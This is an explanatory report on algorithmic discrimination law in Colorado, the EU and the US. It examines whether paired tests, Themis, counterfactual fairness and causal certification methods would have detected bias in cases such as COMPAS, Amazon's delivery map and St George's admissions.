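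As of early December 2026, Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but the details were still in dispute. The state issued draft rules on 6 October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months to comply, and complained that the state had not estimated the cost. The attorney general's office offered instead to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations want stronger rules. The status of enforcement is also unclear. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that the state had suspended enforcement after xAI sued over the earlier law, but Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave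 1 January as the deadline in late November.

The European Union's AI Act has the most demanding rules. It classes systems used for hiring, credit scoring, welfare and many police purposes as high-risk. Their makers must examine training data for possible bias, keep logs, and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The act also lets developers process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, when they need it to detect and correct bias. Lowry and Macpherson likewise argued that nobody could protect minority applicants at St George's without identifying them.

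Under the EU's AI Act, makers of systems for hiring and most other high-risk uses assess their own products, so the act does not generally require an outside audit like New York's. The requirements for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit.

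### Federal policy since 2025

The executive order of 23 April 2025 opposed disparate-impact enforcement, and US government agencies have since retreated from it. They include the EEOC, which had supported Mobley's lawsuit only a year before the order.

The consequences depend on who else can sue. Private plaintiffs can still bring job cases like Mobley's under Title VII, and housing cases like Louis's because the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims in housing in 2015. States can also enforce their own laws, as Massachusetts did against Earnest. But in December 2025 the Justice Department also removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules for organisations that receive its grants, such as police departments. The Supreme Court decided in 2001 that individuals cannot sue for disparate impact under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, so nobody else can bring these claims under that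 law if the department does not.

Private lawsuits are also a slow substitute for EEOC investigations. Mobley's case is nearly four years old, and his lawyers still lack data that the EEOC could have demanded from employers.

Another executive order, in December 2025, criticised Colorado's original law by name, arguing that a ban on algorithmic discrimination could force AI models to give false results to avoid differences between groups. That worry may be fair when a developer equalises the results of a program that already predicts accurately. It doesn't apply to the health-care program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, which became fairer and more accurate when they corrected it.

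### The case for and against mandatory audits

The best argument for compulsory audits is that rejected people can rarely detect the bias themselves. Louis learned her score, but most job applicants never learn that they were scored. A company that tests voluntarily can keep the results secret, as Workday has. Publishing results also seems to push companies to act, since the three named in Gender Shades improved their programs within months.

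Opponents object to the cost, which falls hardest on small firms, and to the use of impact ratios. An impact ratio does not account for qualifications, so a low ratio may have a lawful explanation, and employers can treat individuals unequally even when the ratio is perfect. Employers might also hire to improve the ratio instead of choosing the best candidates, or show customers and courts a favourable audit as if it proved that their software was fair. Employers choose and pay the auditors, who therefore have little reason to look for problems beyond the required table.

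New York's experience is stronger evidence against that particular law than against requiring audits. The city let employers judge whether they were covered, set no standard for results and hardly checked compliance. Meta's settlement had numerical targets, an outside reviewer and a judge who could enforce it, and it reduced the disparities that were measured. Its gaps came from what the parties chose to measure. An audit law built on that model would cost more, but regulators could limit it to widely used products such as Workday's, where one test could cover thousands of employers.

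Under California employment rules in force since October 2025, an employer's testing for bias, or its failure to test, can count as evidence when an applicant sues. The rules give employers a reason to test without prescribing a ratio. But an employer that wants credit for its tests must show the results to the court, and one whose tests went badly may prefer to share the results only with its lawyers.

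## Would these tests have found the bias in the cases?

An employer that decides to test its hiring software still has to choose a test. Many software engineers recommend paired tests. They usually argue that classifiers have harmed people, that tests before release would have found the faults, and that developers should therefore run such tests.

The first step is well supported. The second depends on how each program worked, because changing a protected attribute can alter a decision only if the program takes that attribute as an input. In the best-known cases, it usually didn't:

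| Case | Was the protected attribute an input? | What changing only that attribute would show | What revealed the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| St George's | Yes, sex and a race label | Bias | Collier's paired test |
| Same-day delivery | No | Nothing | A map of delivery areas laid over census data |
| COMPAS | Race no, sex yes | Nothing for race, probably a difference for sex | A comparison of scores with later arrests |
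| Amazon's recruiting tool | Probably not | Nothing, unless the tester also changed the wording | Amazon's own engineers |
| Face recognition | No, only a photo | There is no field to change | Error rates on labelled photos |
| Health-care program | No | Nothing | A comparison of scores with patients' health |
| Dutch risk model | Yes, Dutch or not | Different risk scores | The data protection authority's investigation |

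A paired test would have found the bias at St George's and the Dutch tax office, but the people in charge already knew what it would show. Franglen had written the penalties himself, and the tax office had deliberately included nationality. The test would have been more useful to outsiders. When the tax office denied in 2017 that it used nationality to select people for checks, the data protection authority could have disproved this by submitting the same application twice, once as a Dutch parent and once as a foreign one. It would have had to compare the scores, because changing the nationality would rarely have changed the score enough to trigger a manual check.

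The recruiting tool is a borderline case. An engineer who changed "women's chess club captain" to "chess club captain" would have found the penalty, but only if they already suspected the word "women's". For face recognition, a tester would have to edit the skin colour in a photo.

These cases are not a random sample of biased software, because faults that developers fix before release rarely become public. Paired tests may therefore have prevented harm that nobody recorded. Still, most of the cases that made fairness testing seem urgent are poor evidence for paired tests.

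### What Themis could have found at Amazon

Galhotra and colleagues write that, in the case of Amazon's same-day delivery, Themis "could have analyzed the software and detected the discrimination prior to deployment". But they also acknowledge that the software did not explicitly consider race.

Like the imaginary bank's postcode rule, such a program scores zero for race on both of Themis's measures over all possible inputs. Only the gap between groups, measured on a realistic population (a form of what Themis calls apparent discrimination), could have shown the bias.

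Galhotra and colleagues understood this and use the delivery case to explain why apparent discrimination matters, but they did not evaluate that measure in their experiments. The user has to supply the population, and Themis gives no confidence level because the result depends on how representative the user's data are.

Amazon would have had to give Themis a list of residents with their race and ZIP code. Themis would then have calculated the share of each racial group that had same-day delivery and subtracted the lowest share from the highest. Bloomberg did much the same with a map and census data. The features that distinguish Themis, such as generating inputs at random and pruning the search, would not have helped.

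The COMPAS example has the same problem. Galhotra and colleagues cite ProPublica's findings about race, but Themis would have reported no causal discrimination by race. It might have reported a difference by sex, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered acceptable.

### Changing the proxies too

Changing other facts along with the protected attribute can improve a paired test. *FairLay-ML* (Yu, Carreon and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that generates tests much as Themis does and then lets the user adjust them. In one test on the census data, a classifier predicted a high income for a Black cleaner listed as a husband who worked 80 hours a week. Changing only his sex lowered the prediction. When the researchers also changed "husband" to "wife", the prediction went back up, so the drop came from the impossible combination of "female" and "husband".

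Yu and colleagues picked 100 test cases at random and corrected them by hand. The simple test had flagged 20.4% of the cases that turned out not to be discriminatory and missed 27.5% of the discriminatory ones. These percentages fit 10 of 49 cases and 14 of 51, so correcting the cases changed about a quarter of the results. The sample is small and comes from one dataset, and the researchers decided which corrections were natural, but the error rate is high for a test that supposedly needs no human judgement.

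People also disagree about what to change. Yu and colleagues asked 17 students to turn a man in the data into a comparable woman who would get a worse prediction. Nine succeeded, by changing two to seven facts. Other students reviewed the results and found all of them realistic, but in half of the 12 reviews they objected that the woman was no longer close enough to the original man.

A tester can easily replace "husband" with "wife", but in the delivery case would have to decide where a Black resident of Chicago's South Side would live if he were white.

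### Counterfactual fairness

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) proposed a systematic way to answer such questions. It defines a decision as fair to a person if the decision would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. Unlike a paired test, which changes only the group, this definition lets everything that depends on the group change too.

It requires a causal model, which is a set of equations for how each fact about a person depends on others. The analyst first uses the person's record to infer background factors that nobody recorded. Then the analyst changes the protected attribute, recalculates everything that depends on it, and runs the classifier on the result. The condition is

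*P(Ŷ(a) = y | x, a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | x, a)*

for every possible decision *y* and every other group *a′*. Here *a* is the person's actual group and *x* the rest of the record. *Ŷ(a′)* is the decision the person would have got as a member of the other group.

Kusner and colleagues give the example of an insurer that charges more for red cars. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. Suppose a driver's liking for red cars is *X = A + U*, where *A* is 1 for that race and 0 for everyone else, and *U* is aggressiveness. A driver with *A* = 1 and *X* = 3 has *U* = 2. If her *A* had been 0, her *X* would have been 2.

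| Pricing rule | Actual price | Only race changed | Race and liking for red cars changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 × *X* | $300 | $300 | $200 |
| $100 × (*X* − *A*) | $200 | $300 | $200 |

The first rule ignores race, so it passes a paired test, but it isn't counterfactually fair because it charges this driver $100 more due to her race. The second rule uses race to correct for the preference and charges only for aggressiveness, so it is counterfactually fair but fails the paired test. A program can therefore pass either test and fail the other.

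Kusner and colleagues applied their method to records of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades. They assumed that a hidden factor, knowledge, affects college grades, entrance-exam scores and first-year grades, and that it doesn't depend on race or sex. Predicting from estimated knowledge alone gave a typical error of 0.929, compared with 0.894 for a model that left out race and sex and 0.873 for one that used everything. The model that left out race and sex still gave different predictions when they changed a student's race in the causal model and let the exam scores and grades change with it, a difference that a paired test would have missed.

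That finding depends on the causal model, which may be wrong. Kusner and colleagues concede that the model's assumptions generally can't be tested, even with experiments, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that someone also has to choose which imagined worlds to compare. Two analysts with Amazon's data could imagine the same South Side resident in different neighbourhoods and reach different verdicts.

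The result may not justify this effort. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt, 2022) argues that any counterfactually fair program gives each group the same rate of each decision, and that any program with equal rates can be made counterfactually fair with a trivial change. The law-school model illustrates the first claim, because it assumes that knowledge has the same distribution in every group, so predictions based only on knowledge must too. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes the equivalence. If Rosenblatt is right, Bloomberg's comparison of same-day delivery coverage by race would have given much the same answer without a causal model.

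### Certifying a bank's system

*On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models* (Chockler and Halpern, 2022) considers what a regulator would have to check before approving a bank's lending software. The bank reveals the program's inputs and how it computes them from applicants' data, and lets the regulator submit test applications. The bank can keep the rest secret.

A paired test can miss a proxy. Suppose religion is protected and a bank's software scans social media to see which religious holidays an applicant celebrates. If the applicant had a different religion, they would probably celebrate different holidays. But when a tester changes only the religion on the form, the old posts are still online, so the decision stays the same.

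The regulator can declare some inputs allowed even though they correlate with a protected attribute. Salary is the obvious example, if the bank shows that it couldn't lend sensibly without it. The regulator then makes three checks:

1. She samples applications to confirm that the inputs are what the bank says they are. A dishonest bank could change the last digit of every salary to 0 for men and 1 for women, and then base its decisions on sex while appearing to use only salary.
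2. She looks for proxies among the inputs she has not allowed. These should reveal nothing about an applicant's sex or race beyond what the allowed inputs already reveal.
3. She changes the protected attribute, holds the allowed inputs fixed, and confirms that the decision stays the same.

The second check uses real applicants. For the imaginary bank's postcode rule, purples are 50% of all applicants but only 27% of those in the north. Chockler and Halpern divide this difference by the standard deviation, which gives about 0.45, and compare the result with a threshold that the regulator sets. At a threshold of 0.1, the postcode would fail. The regulator also has to check combinations of inputs. Pet ownership may be equally common among men and women but correlated with high salaries only among men, so pet ownership and salary together reveal something about sex.

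Allowing an input can make a system fail a check even when it approves every applicant. Suppose a bank lends to anyone with a high salary or low impulsivity. All the women who apply have low salaries and low impulsivity, and all the men have high salaries and high impulsivity, so everyone gets a loan. If the regulator allows salary, the third check changes a woman's sex and raises her impulsivity to the male level, but keeps her salary low. The bank would then refuse her, so the system fails the check.

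Chockler and Halpern prove that checking fairness for every possible applicant is, in the worst case, as hard as checking that a logical formula is true for every combination of its variables. With 1,000 yes-or-no inputs, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible applicants. They argue that this matters little in practice, because the regulator can check one applicant quickly and needs to check only people who apply. They leave a more serious difficulty open. The bank may have better software than the regulator and find proxies that she can't detect.

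They did not try the framework on a real bank. In the delivery case, Amazon would surely have asked a regulator to allow the concentration of Prime members as an input. The map might have passed if the regulator had agreed. Otherwise, the second check would probably have caught the bias.

### Adding group audits

Comparing groups on real data is simpler, and outsiders found the bias in same-day delivery, COMPAS and face recognition this way. It would also have worked at St George's, where the school could have compared interview rates using the program's own race labels. It would have worked for the health-care program only if the auditor had compared patients' health rather than their bills.

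*Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (Das, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) examined 204 public software projects that used ready-made code for detecting or reducing bias. The developers measured fairness between groups more often than fairness to individuals. They also struggled to work out what fairness meant for their own project, which the ready-made code can't determine.

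Group audits need data that many companies don't collect. AI Synapse, a vendor of hiring software, writes in *Decision Traces* (2026) that its system "cannot discriminate on attributes it never sees". A paired test would find no such discrimination, just as it would have found none by race in COMPAS. But the company's dataset contains no demographic fields, so nobody could use it alone to check whether the system favours one group. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) notes that measures of group and counterfactual fairness can't be applied directly when demographic information is incomplete.

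### Can anyone change only race?

Some scholars reject the assumption behind both paired tests and counterfactual fairness that race can be changed while everything else stays the same. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, takes her title from a television sketch in which the Black comedian wears white make-up to see how New York treats a white man. She argues that such experiments reduce race to its outward signs. If race is a product of history and social practice, as most academics say they believe, it affects what a person's other characteristics mean to people. A degree from Howard, a historically Black university, may suggest something different to an employer if the graduate is white.

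Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, extend the argument to causal models. These models assume modularity, meaning that an analyst can change one link without affecting the others. The paper compares this assumption to treating Sunday Mass as an effect of being Catholic. If every Catholic went to synagogue on Saturday instead, the word "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing, because Mass is part of what Catholicism is.

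Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same argument about Berkeley's graduate admissions, where the gap between men and women disappears if an analyst holds the choice of department fixed. They argue that the expectation that men study mathematics is part of what being a man or a woman means in our society, so holding department fixed removes part of what the analyst set out to study. They don't conclude that Berkeley discriminated. They think that question requires a moral argument about what the university owed its applicants, and that separating direct from indirect effects can't replace that argument.

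The usual reply is that these experiments measure the effect of perceived race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) call this the predominant view in causal inference. This view suits résumé studies, where employers see only a name, but it doesn't help much with a program that never perceives race and still disadvantages Black people.

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) gives a better answer. It describes a bird trained to peck at anything red. Changing an object from red to blue also changes its exact shade, say from crimson to cyan, but redness can still cause the peck. Red is a coarser description of the same colour. The paper treats race in the same way, as a coarse description of many finer facts, so changing race always means changing some of those facts.

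The analyst has to list which specific facts count as part of race, then check that different ways of changing race have roughly the same effect. In a résumé study, replacing Emily with Lakisha should change callbacks about as much as replacing Jill with Ebony. If only one pair of names makes a difference, race is probably the wrong explanation.

This answers the objection that causal tests of race make no sense, but Mossé and colleagues accept that writing the list requires moral judgement. If living on the South Side is part of being Black in Chicago, a test that changes race must also change the ZIP code, and Amazon's map fails the test, but if it is a separate fact, the map passes. Chockler and Halpern's regulator faces much the same choice when she decides which inputs to allow.

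The objection is weaker against tests of software than against tests of people. Collier could change the race and sex entered on the form and leave everything else the same, so he needed no theory of race to show from the change in score that the program used them. The objection applies mainly when a test finds no effect, because a program that ignores a field called "race" may still respond to much of what race means in practice.

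### How engineering papers retell the cases

Engineering papers often describe the cases in a sentence or two, which can leave out details that determine whether a test would have found the bias. For example, Galhotra and colleagues write that Amazon's delivery software "made decisions that prevented minority neighborhoods from participating", but Amazon never disclosed how much of the delivery map its software drew and how much its managers drew.

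Amazon ended its hiring algorithm project itself, partly because the tool worked so badly, though recruiters did look at its recommendations. Yu and colleagues write that Amazon "had to deactivate a hiring algorithm that was biased against female applicants", which suggests instead that a working system was rejecting women until someone forced Amazon to stop.

Das and colleagues describe COMPAS as an algorithm "used by different prisons in the US to predict future criminals", and cite ProPublica's finding that it wrongly labelled Black people high-risk twice as often as white people. ProPublica calculated those error rates for people awaiting trial in one Florida county, and counted both medium and high scores as high-risk.

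Three examples can't show how common such mistakes are. The mistakes don't affect how well the papers' tools work, but they weaken the argument for using those tools, because a reader could easily assume that each case involved a finished program with a fault that a developer could have found by changing one field. St George's is a much better example for a paper on paired tests, since Collier found the bias that way.
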